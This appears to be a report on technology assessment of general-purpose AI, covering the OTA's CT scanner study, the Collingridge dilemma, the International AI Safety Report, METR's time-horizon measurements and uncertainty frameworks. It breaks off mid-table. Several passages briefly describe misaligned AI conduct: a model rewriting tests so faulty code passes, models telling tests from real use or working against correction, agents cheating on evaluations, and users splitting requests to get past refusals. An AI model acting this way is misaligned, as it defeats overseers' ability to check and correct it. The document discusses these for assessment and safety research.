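# Technology assessment of general-purpose AI: finding the uncertainties and research fields that matter early

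## What is technology assessment, and why does its timing matter?

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's possible consequences, done to inform public decisions about it. Assessors study effects on health, the economy, the environment, law and politics, including unintended effects, and usually report to a parliament or government. The practice began in the United States in the 1960s. The *Handbook of Technology Assessment* has chapters on nuclear power, autonomous vehicles, genome editing and chatbots. In recent years assessors have turned to general-purpose AI, AI systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks.

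An American study from the 1970s shows what an assessment produces and for whom. The computed tomography (CT) scanner combines X-ray equipment with a computer to make cross-sectional images of the body. The Mayo Clinic installed the first commercial unit in the United States in June 1973. Four years later, American hospitals and clinics had 401 of them, at about half a million dollars each. Two Senate committees asked the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that worked for Congress, to study the scanners. The Committee on Finance wanted to know what they cost and how useful they were. The Committee on Human Resources was concerned more broadly that expensive machines, unlike drugs, did not have to be proven safe and effective before anyone could use them.

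The Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1978) found that scanners had spread before anyone had completed well-designed studies of their efficacy. The studies available by mid-1977 put the accuracy of head scans at 80 to 100 percent, but there was little information on whether a scan changed a patient's treatment or improved anyone's health. The report also found that planning laws required review of large hospital purchases but exempted private physicians, even those who placed their scanners inside hospitals. A scanner could earn its owner between $51,000 and $291,000 a year. The report set out seven alternatives for Congress, from a formal process for evaluating new medical technologies to a complete restructuring of how the country paid for care. It made no recommendations, leaving the decision to the committees.

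### From Washington to the European parliaments

In the 1960s the President had scientific advisers but Congress had very few, so members often had to judge a costly programme on the testimony of the scientists who had proposed it. The idea of technology assessment grew out of this imbalance. In 1967 Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, introduced a bill for a Technology Assessment Board. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) reprints his statement of what the work should involve. He sorted consequences into desirable, undesirable and uncertain ones. He thought further research was often warranted when early information showed that an effect would occur but not how severe it would be. He also wanted assessors to concentrate on short-term effects that they could predict with a useful degree of probability, and to leave slow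 changes in people's values largely aside, a limit that suits AI less well than it suits a scanner.

At a hearing in 1970, an academic critic told Daddario's subcommittee that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible" because societies are too complex for anyone to trace the effects of a technology, even in hindsight. The critic argued that markets should guide technology instead. Others feared that technology assessment would become "technology arrestment", a way of stopping innovation.

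Congress passed *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which required the new Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Office also had to identify areas where its estimates needed more supporting research or data. This second duty links assessment to research policy, because people who have just searched the evidence for gaps are well placed to identify studies that would fill them.

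The Office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other products. Its critics in Congress complained that its reports arrived too late for the legislative calendar and that it duplicated the work of other bodies. In 1995, during a drive to shrink the government, Congress stopped its funding, and it closed on September 29, according to its staff in *The OTA Legacy*. Congress never repealed its founding statute. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, later took up part of the work and produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019.

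By then the practice was established in Europe. The German parliament founded its own office in 1990, and Britain, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the European Parliament, among others, have comparable bodies. Armin Grunwald, who has headed the German office since 2002, describes its working rules in a long interview, *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026). The parliament chooses the topics. The researchers work independently and present alternative options instead of firm recommendations, much as the Americans did with the scanner. Grunwald compares assessors to mapmakers who draw the roads into the future and mark the drawbacks and likely conflicts along each, while others decide which road to take.

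Assessors now work in several ways, and four of them matter for AI.

- Expert assessment is the classical form. A team of specialists studies the evidence and writes a report, taking in outside views through interviews and written statements.
- Participatory assessment brings citizens and interested groups into the work itself, for example as members of a panel that questions experts and draws its own conclusions. It spread from the 1980s, after the sociologist Brian Wynne and others had criticised the expert form as technocratic.
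- Constructive assessment, which Dutch researchers did much to develop, takes place while engineers are still designing the technology. Assessors feed what they learn about users and social effects back into the design, so the engineers are the audience more than the legislators are.
- Hermeneutic assessment examines the visions and predictions that people attach to a technology: what these mean, who puts them forward, and what they reveal about present hopes and fears. It suits technologies so new that there are few actual effects to study.

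### General-purpose AI as an emerging technology

Most older AI programs did one job, such as filtering spam or playing chess. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about a medical scan, all from instructions in ordinary language. Its developers produce this behaviour through training rather than by writing rules for it. They first train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict large amounts of text and other data. Then they train it further by rewarding answers and actions that people or automatic checks rate highly.

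Nobody writes the resulting system's aims down in its code, and this is where the problem of alignment comes from. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including in situations that their training did not cover. Suppose a company asks an AI system to repair a program so that it passes its tests. The system could fix the fault. It could also rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. If the automatic check only counts passed tests, both earn the same reward, and the developers cannot tell from the score which habit they have trained. (Writers on technology assessment, including Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also use "alignment" for bringing firms, regulators and citizens to terms with one another, which is a different subject.)

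Whether such a technology is still "emerging" depends on what the word means, and people use it loosely. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) reviewed twelve published definitions and identified five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. They judge all five relative to the technology's field of origin.

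General-purpose AI is radically novel in what it does, even though neural networks are decades old. Rotolo and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of wireless, which began as laboratory equipment and became radically new each time it entered another field. AI has also grown fast, even for software, at least since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Coherence means that a technology has acquired an identity and a lasting community of its own. AI has a shared training recipe and many specialists, although the label covers chatbots, coding agents and image generators whose boundaries keep moving. Its impact is already prominent in programming and may become so across most of the economy. AI also has the fifth attribute, since specialists disagree about how likely the various outcomes are (uncertainty) and people disagree about how to describe and value them (ambiguity).

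So AI qualifies, and general-purpose AI is plainly in the second of the three phases that Rotolo and colleagues describe. In the first, a technology is highly novel, hardly growing and little more than a concept. In the second, its growth and impact take off while its novelty starts to decline. Only in the third do analysts know enough about the outcomes to perhaps attach probabilities to them. An "early" assessment of general-purpose AI therefore takes place after companies have built products on it and before anyone has good probabilities for its outcomes.

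### The Collingridge dilemma

The question of when to assess a technology is nearly as old as technology assessment itself. In the mid-1970s, a congressional Subcommittee on Health asked the Office of Technology Assessment, for a study of medical technologies, at what point in research and development an assessment could be done. David Collingridge, a British researcher, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why assessing at any point has drawbacks.

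Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. He wrote that early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. The early information problem and the later power problem together make up the Collingridge dilemma.

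Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Today these effects are obvious but hard to change quickly. Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for what happens in between, as other technologies adjust to the first one until changing it means changing all of them. Genus and Stirling point out that he also saw obstacles besides cost. Competing firms or states come to focus only on improving their current path and stop exploring others, and experts with a stake in an established technology shield it from criticism.

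The CT scanner went through both halves of the dilemma within about four years. In 1973 there was no evidence to justify restricting it, and by 1977 physicians had made it a standard part of neurology and its owners were earning good money from it. The case was still mild, because a scanner is a separate object that hospitals typically wrote off over five years, and a hospital that regretted buying one had lost half a million dollars and little else.

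### Decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge looked for a way out of the dilemma, though readers often take it as a reason for despair. He thought that early prediction was impossible and that decision makers would always make mistakes, so he focused on the power half of the dilemma rather than the information half. He advised decision makers to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision "highly corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and they can undo it at little expense.

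Genus and Stirling summarise practical ways to keep a technology flexible. They advise keeping several technical options available, so that nobody depends on one, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Where the cost of a remedy is unknown, they advise choosing the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice turns out to be wrong. Collingridge looked for four signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle, among other cases. He also described how planners' forecasts can lead to inflexibility. Planners forecast generous growth in electricity demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast appear to have been right.

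General-purpose AI shows some of these signs but not others. Training the most capable systems takes a great deal of capital and very large, specialised data centres. But lead times are short, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace or withdraw it in a day. Once the company has published a model's files, however, it cannot recall the copies.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, apply the Collingridge dilemma to AI. They argue that continuous deployment in critical infrastructure makes the dilemma worse, because people may recognise the harm only after it has occurred. They present the European Union's AI Act as a response in keeping with Collingridge's ideas. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which developers try out a system before they sell it and authorities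 can halt the trial if serious problems appear. Sandboxes make early mistakes easy to correct, but they help much less with harms that appear only when millions of people use a system at once. This is a position paper in favour of regulation, so it presents the strongest case for the Act.

Croy raises a harder objection, which is that correctability costs money and nobody can know early on how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, then no one could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes might turn out to be rare or trivial, in which case the money would have been wasted. Keeping as many options open as possible doesn't help either, since every decision closes some options and opens others, and what matters is whether the desirable ones remain. Collingridge's defence was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without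 knowing how it will interact with the world. This seems right for comparing two designs, since a model that its developer can switch off is easier to correct than one that its developer can't, whatever happens next. But Croy's argument is stronger when deciding how much to spend on the more correctable design, because the extra money is only worth spending if some of the mistakes are likely to be severe.

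Croy's own solution starts from the view that most technologies lie somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because so much about cars was already familiar. When people know very little, Croy recommends pursuing a varied set of options and making sure that some of them are correctable. People can commit themselves further as they learn more. An assessor can work this way without a full forecast, as long as they know which mistakes would be both serious and hard to reverse, and what research would show whether those mistakes are coming.

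Alignment belongs near the top of any such list for AI because it affects both halves of the dilemma. Collingridge's remedy depends on people discovering a mistake quickly and being able to correct it. A system that behaved well in its developers' tests but differently elsewhere would keep them from discovering the mistake, and a system that pursued an unintended aim might work against the correction. Alignment researchers use "corrigible" in their own sense, to describe an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

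## How is general-purpose AI assessed, and what makes it harder than earlier technologies?

Assessors of general-purpose AI take much the same steps as the team that studied the CT scanner. They choose a scope, describe the state of the technology, work out whom it affects and what could follow, set out options, and send the draft to reviewers. The largest example so far is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. World leaders at a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, had asked for a shared evidence base. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the report, which is now in its second edition. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed.

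### From scope to review

Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems. The first edition, a year earlier, had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which they now leave to other bodies. This choice affects every later step of the assessment, because assessors rarely find harms outside the scope they set.

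To describe the technology's current state, the writers drew on evidence published before December 2025. They call AI's capabilities "jagged" because leading systems scored over 80 percent on graduate-level science questions but often miscounted the objects in a picture. A pop-up advertisement could also derail an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer with little supervision. To look ahead to 2030, the writers used expert forecasts and four scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

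The scanner affected patients, physicians and whoever paid for the scans. AI affects far more people. At least 700 million were using leading systems every week when Bengio and colleagues wrote, so they could only describe broad groups. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 percent. Models also worked better for some users than for others. In one study they correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopia.

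Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The eight include cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable answers, loss of human control and lost jobs. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have documented criminals using AI in cyberattacks, but for risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. On jobs, they found no effect on overall employment, but some signs that employers wanted fewer early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

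Like the Office of Technology Assessment, the writers describe options without recommending any. They explain, for example, that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, that users can sometimes get around these refusals by splitting a request into smaller steps, and that several layers of safeguards work better than one.

Subject specialists reviewed the early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to civil society groups and companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop many of the systems under assessment, were among the reviewers. These companies can correct mistakes about their own products, but they also have an interest in how the text describes them. The writers kept full control over the content to guard against that interest.

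### The evidence gaps

Bengio and colleagues list gaps in the evidence so that researchers can work on them. These are among the most important:

- Outsiders know little about how companies develop, test and protect their most advanced models, especially models that only the company's own staff use.
- Testers can rarely prove that a model is unable to do something dangerous, because its performance depends on the examples and instructions they happen to try.
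- Some models may have seen the test questions during training. Most developers do not track or disclose this, so nobody knows how far it inflates the scores.
- Studies disagree on how much AI helps people at work. In one, experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19 percent on complex tasks.
- There is little systematic data on how common AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity.

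These gaps require different kinds of work. Companies could close much of the gap in knowledge about AI development by publishing what they already know. Economists could learn more about AI's effect on work from further trials with newer models. Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder, because more tests of the same kind won't settle the question, particularly now that some models can distinguish tests from real use. This gap requires new testing methods, which makes it the clearest candidate for a priority research field.

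### Who assesses AI, and for whom

Other institutions assess AI under different conditions. *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) describes how members of parliament steer the German office, TAB. A small group of members chooses topics by consensus from their colleagues' proposals. The same group comments on the draft by TAB's researchers and outside experts and must approve the final version, again by consensus. The Government Accountability Office does comparable work for the US Congress.

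The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). On July 1, 2026, the panel released a preliminary report covering seven domains that range from the economy to child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

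METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs its own tests of AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it also worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff, but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published report.

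| Assessor | Independence | Access to models | Speed | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Writers control the text; a British government institute helps run the secretariat | Published evidence | Second edition came a year after the first | Policymakers worldwide |
| TAB | Researchers work independently; members of parliament choose topics and approve reports | Publications and outside experts | Work starts once parliament passes a resolution | German parliament |
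| UN panel | Members are independent of governments and companies | Existing research | Preliminary report in 2026, full report due in 2027 | All 193 member states |
| METR at Anthropic | Philanthropies are METR's main funders; Anthropic could redact the report | Internal data, including results from unreleased models | 11 weeks of work, published a week later | The public, in redacted form |

METR had the closest access to the technology, but only by accepting the company's conditions. The other three bodies avoid that problem but have to wait for others to publish. The UN panel's consensus rule makes its findings hard for governments to dismiss, but it also excludes evidence that specialists still dispute, which an early assessment depends on. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two counts for less than agreement between independent bodies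 would. The Standard also reports that the panel found most countries, even advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Their governments have to rely on assessments like these.

### A technology without a fixed use

General-purpose AI is harder to assess than earlier technologies because it has no single purpose to test it against. The Office of Technology Assessment could ask whether a head scan was accurate because everyone knew what the scanner was for. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. Nobody had designed the models to do this. The possible ability came with a general improvement in scientific knowledge, and the companies discovered the problem only because they had thought to test for it.

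Users also change the technology after its release. They connect a model to a web browser or a company's files, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and it can then do things it could not do in the original tests. An assessor who tests a model on its release day has therefore examined only one of the many systems that people will build with it. To avoid this problem, Bengio and colleagues organise their report by type of harm instead of use, which works well for harms that people have already thought of.

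Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2019 that general-purpose technologies strain the methods of responsible innovation, which means anticipating a technology's effects and involving the public while researchers are still developing it. This is much easier when people know what the product is and who will use it. In 2019 few people had knowingly used a language model, so assessors had to imagine nearly all of its uses. By July 2026 more than a billion people were using conversational AI every week, according to The National, and assessors can now study how they use it. Brundage's point still holds for the next model, because nobody has yet seen how people will use it.

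Developers can't always predict what the next model will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models did not get steadily better at this as they grew, but their performance jumped when researchers told them to work step by step. The researchers had not retrained the models, so an assessor who had tested them beforehand would have underestimated them. Specialists disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and better methods may make some of them predictable.

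Forecasters can also misjudge the overall pace of AI progress. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

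### Test scores and real effects

Much of the evidence about AI consists of test scores, and METR's "time horizon" is probably the best known of them. METR first pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results become a single number. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, P, to the time t that a task takes a human. With the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis, the curve has this form:

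P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half, so an agent with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent can work, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

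Critics object to several parts of this approach. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, since the main weakness of these systems is their unreliability. In Bengio and colleagues' report, the best systems had a horizon of just over two hours at 50 percent success, but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. METR replies that both horizons have grown at similar rates. This answers doubts about the trend, but not the objection that the horizon is much shorter when systems must be more reliable.

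*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as those that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes quite easily, while going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although both are tenfold increases.

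The tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that METR itself had acknowledged and that Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. A computer scores every task, the agent never has to deal with anyone else, and few tasks have penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI could replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion about jobs seems fair, but the time horizon is still useful for comparing models on the same tasks.

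Studies of real work suggest that the gap between AI's test results and its performance at work is large. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index of test results. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts that extend METR's trend, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply.

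An assessor should therefore expect test scores to overstate how useful a model is at work. The same tests can understate a model's dangerous abilities, because testers may not find the instructions that bring out its best performance, as happened with addition.

### What only the companies know

When the Office of Technology Assessment studied scanners, it could count the machines in hospitals and read what physicians had published about them. Much of the evidence about AI is inside a few companies. METR's work at Anthropic shows how an outside assessor could read every public source carefully and still misjudge the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company had trained three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the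 rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Results from the internal models made that position untenable.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most convincing, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable safety concern, though withholding the details also protects the company's trade secrets. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

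Whether they should depends partly on METR's independence. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR receives free computing credits from the major AI companies, but no money. It could enter Anthropic only because the company invited it. But its finding was awkward for Anthropic, which had said in August that its models had not yet doubled the pace of its research and had promised stricter security for when they did. METR estimated that the pace had about doubled by October. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, though, and some investors may have liked the news.

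### Assessments that age within months

METR's figures also show how quickly findings about AI go out of date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between them came OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025), and GPT-5 in August 2025, at two to three hours depending on the version of METR's task set. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, 24 times the figure for o1. Over those 17 months the horizon doubled about every four months, whereas it had doubled about every seven months on average since 2019.

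The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues gave a time horizon of just over two hours, which was accurate for its evidence from before December 2025. In the month it was published, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about six times that. The report also listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including carrying out projects of several days independently and solving mathematical problems that require new insight. By November 2026, an Anthropic engineer had asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that runs on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. AI had also helped to settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years, as Rodriguez notes.

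Tests of general-purpose AI also become less useful as models improve. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them, even though it had moved to a larger task set in January (METR, 2026). Its time-horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's method in November, when other people were still quoting the old estimates. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

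In an assessment of general-purpose AI, a list of what AI can't do may be wrong within months, but an explanation of how training produces a model's behaviour, or of why nobody can recall a model once its files are public, stays useful for years. Assessors who have to publish yearly can put most of their effort into such explanations and refer readers to a frequently updated source for the parts that date quickly.

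### Generative AI as an assessor's tool

Assessors can use AI tools to keep up with developments in AI. Jahnel and colleagues describe four uses of generative AI in technology assessment: writing and illustrating texts, searching the literature, analysing documents, and generating ideas. They mention "living reviews", in which AI finds new studies and people continually update a summary of the evidence. Such reviews could help keep assessments from going out of date. Institutes in Karlsruhe and Vienna have been trying out the tools and recording how they affect the work.

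Two researchers at the Karlsruhe institute are sceptical. Eppler and Heil (2025), in *Generative KI für TA*, trace the errors of generative AI to seven structural causes, which they expect to persist as the models improve:

- The training data come mostly from the internet and have gaps that users cannot see.
- Developers' later corrections can overwrite things that the model had learned correctly.
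- When a user's text conflicts with what the model learned, nobody can predict which will prevail, and the model may simply adopt the user's mistakes.
- Models do not learn continuously, so they lag behind changes in society.
- They cannot take up different social perspectives or accept responsibility for a claim.
- They lack a realistic model of the physical world.
- Their reasoning is unreliable.

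The last of these has not held up well. Eppler and Heil support it with puzzles that a model failed in 2024 after someone changed a detail, but AI has since helped to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. The lag is a more lasting difficulty, and it matters more to assessors than to most people because they study what is new. Before a model can answer a question about a change in society from what it has learned, people have to write about the change, and developers have to train the model on those texts and release it. A model that searches the web can find the texts without being trained on them, but it still can't find a change that nobody has written about. Jahnel and colleagues also say that generative AI is much less suitable for small collections of sources, which are typical of new topics.

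Models also tend to adopt the user's mistakes, which is a particular danger in technology assessment. If an assessor suspects a risk and asks a model about it, the model may repeat the suspicion as if it were a finding. Simulated citizens can't replace a real panel either, because model-generated opinions are more uniform than those of the groups they imitate, as Jahnel and colleagues report from earlier studies.

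Eppler and Heil illustrate their advice with horizon scanning, TAB's regular search for new developments that parliament should know about. AI can help to group the sources, suggest ideas and turn notes into text or slides. People still have to check whether an automatic summary has missed important sources or invented some, which reduces the time saved. Eppler and Heil also worry that assessors who stop reading and summarising for themselves will lose the ability to understand a subject. Jahnel and colleagues add that assessors could come to depend on a few American and Chinese companies, some of whose products they are supposed to assess.

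METR already divides its evaluation work between people and AI. When agents attempt its tasks, language models and keyword searches flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and several people then review the flagged runs. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

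## What kinds of uncertainty are there, and where in an assessment do they lie?

METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon came with a very wide interval, but the interval doesn't cover every reason to doubt the estimate. METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary work, and success may not fall with task length along the curve METR assumes. Anyone who uses the estimate to forecast the AI of 2030 also has to guess how much computing power developers will have by then. More tests of the same kind would narrow the interval but do little to resolve these other doubts. An assessor therefore needs to know which kind of doubt they have before asking for research.

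*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) proposes a way to sort such doubts, meant for analysts who use models to advise governments. A model here is any simplified description of how a system works, such as a diagram of boxes and arrows, a computer program or METR's curve. The paper defines uncertainty as anything short of complete, exact knowledge, and sorts it by where it lies, how deep it is and what causes it.

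### The Walker matrix

The location of an uncertainty is the part of the analysis where knowledge is lacking. METR's time horizon can illustrate each location that Walker and colleagues list.

| Location | What the analyst may not know | Example from the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What belongs inside the problem, and which question to answer | Whether to measure programming or work in general |
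| Model structure | Which factors matter and how they affect one another | Whether success falls smoothly as tasks get longer |
| Technical model | Whether the software and hardware contain errors | A bug in the program that scores the attempts |
| Inputs: system data | The facts about the present system | How long professionals need for each task |
| Inputs: driving forces | Which outside changes will act on the system, and how strongly | How much computing power developers will have in 2030 |
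| Parameters | The values of the model's constants | The horizon h and the steepness b |
| Outcomes | How far off the result is, once all these errors have combined | The true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |

A mistake about context is easy to miss because the analyst may then give a precise answer to the wrong question. Some parameters are exact, like π, and others, like the strength of gravity at a given place, are measured so well that their uncertainty is negligible. Analysts choose the rest from experience or calibrate them, which means adjusting them until the model reproduces past data, as METR does with h and b. A model with many parameters can fit past data closely and still leave each parameter uncertain. A very simple model is more likely to have the wrong structure. METR's curve has only two parameters, and Fithian's finding that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute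 ones suggests that the curve's structure is a bigger concern than its parameter values.

The level of uncertainty is how much is lacking. The scale has five steps:

- Determinism means knowing everything exactly. Nobody ever does, so it only marks the end of the scale.
- Statistical uncertainty is the kind that probabilities describe adequately, such as measurement error.
- Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can list plausible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to give each a probability. The OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030 are of this kind.
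- Under recognised ignorance, analysts know that they do not understand the mechanisms, and they have little basis even for scenarios. Research may cure some of this ignorance but not all of it.
- Total ignorance means not knowing what one doesn't know.

The nature of uncertainty is either a lack of knowledge or inherent variability. We know that a fair coin will come up heads half the time, but variability keeps us from predicting the next throw. If the coin may be bent, we also lack knowledge of how often it lands on heads, which we can gain by throwing it many times. Variability can come from chance in nature, individual behaviour, social and economic change, or unexpected technical breakthroughs. The distinction matters for research policy because further study can reduce a lack of knowledge but may not reduce variability. Walker and colleagues add that research sometimes increases uncertainty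 by showing that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought.

The matrix has a row for each location and columns for the three middle levels and the two natures. Determinism has no column because it never occurs, and total ignorance has none because nobody could fill it in. An uncertainty can go in several boxes, and the entries change as people learn more. The matrix does not rank uncertainties by importance, and even deep ignorance may not matter if it concerns a minor detail. To rank them, analysts need a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the inputs and assumptions and see how much the result changes. Measures of information value take this further.

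### The case against the matrix

Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006) object in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?* that the scheme adopts the modeller's point of view and so misses doubts that may matter more to the decision-maker. Some of these doubts arise before anyone builds a model, when people turn a goal such as safety into something they can measure. Others arise afterwards, when people weigh the results against one another. They also complain that the matrix comes without methods, so an analyst who has classified a doubt correctly still doesn't know what to do about it.

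Another objection, from Norton and colleagues, is that the order of the levels is confused if uncertainty means a state of confidence, because a person can feel certain and be wrong. Sorting uncertainties into categories can also hide how they interact. In many systems the effect of one error depends on the size of another, so adding up the uncertainty in each category does not give the total.

Walker and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. They deliberately took the modeller's view, and offered the matrix as an aid to thinking, for use alongside sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis should reveal interactions, at least if the analyst varies several factors together. Their levels of uncertainty describe how much people know, not how certain they feel, so someone who is certain but wrong is not a counterexample.

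The complaint about methods is harder to answer. For very uncertain situations, Walker and colleagues recommend robust plans, which work in many circumstances, or adaptive plans, which are easy to change. But they don't give a method for each box of the matrix, and they had not yet tried it on a real case. Even Norton and colleagues grant that the matrix is usefully specific about the location of uncertainty, and this is the part most worth keeping.

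### Stirling's four conditions

Andy Stirling's work deals with both values and methods. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) begins with the two quantities that a conventional risk assessor multiplies, the likelihood of an outcome and its magnitude. People may know each of these well or poorly, which gives four conditions. Stirling had already suggested methods for each condition in *Keep it complex* (2010), a short article for scientists who advise governments.

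| Condition | Likelihoods well known? | Outcomes well defined? | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | Probabilistic risk assessment, as for road accidents or familiar diseases |
| Uncertainty | No | Yes | Scenarios, sensitivity analysis, decision rules that need no probabilities |
| Ambiguity | Yes | No | Multicriteria mapping, scenario workshops and other structured deliberation |
| Ignorance | No | No | Reversible and flexible choices, several different approaches at once |

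"Uncertainty" is narrower here than in the Walker matrix. It means that people can list the outcomes but have no firm basis for their probabilities. They can still make a reasoned choice. Suppose a developer must either release an AI system now or test it for six more months, and rates the possible results on a single scale:

| | System is aligned | System is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −50 |
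| Test first | 7 | −5 |

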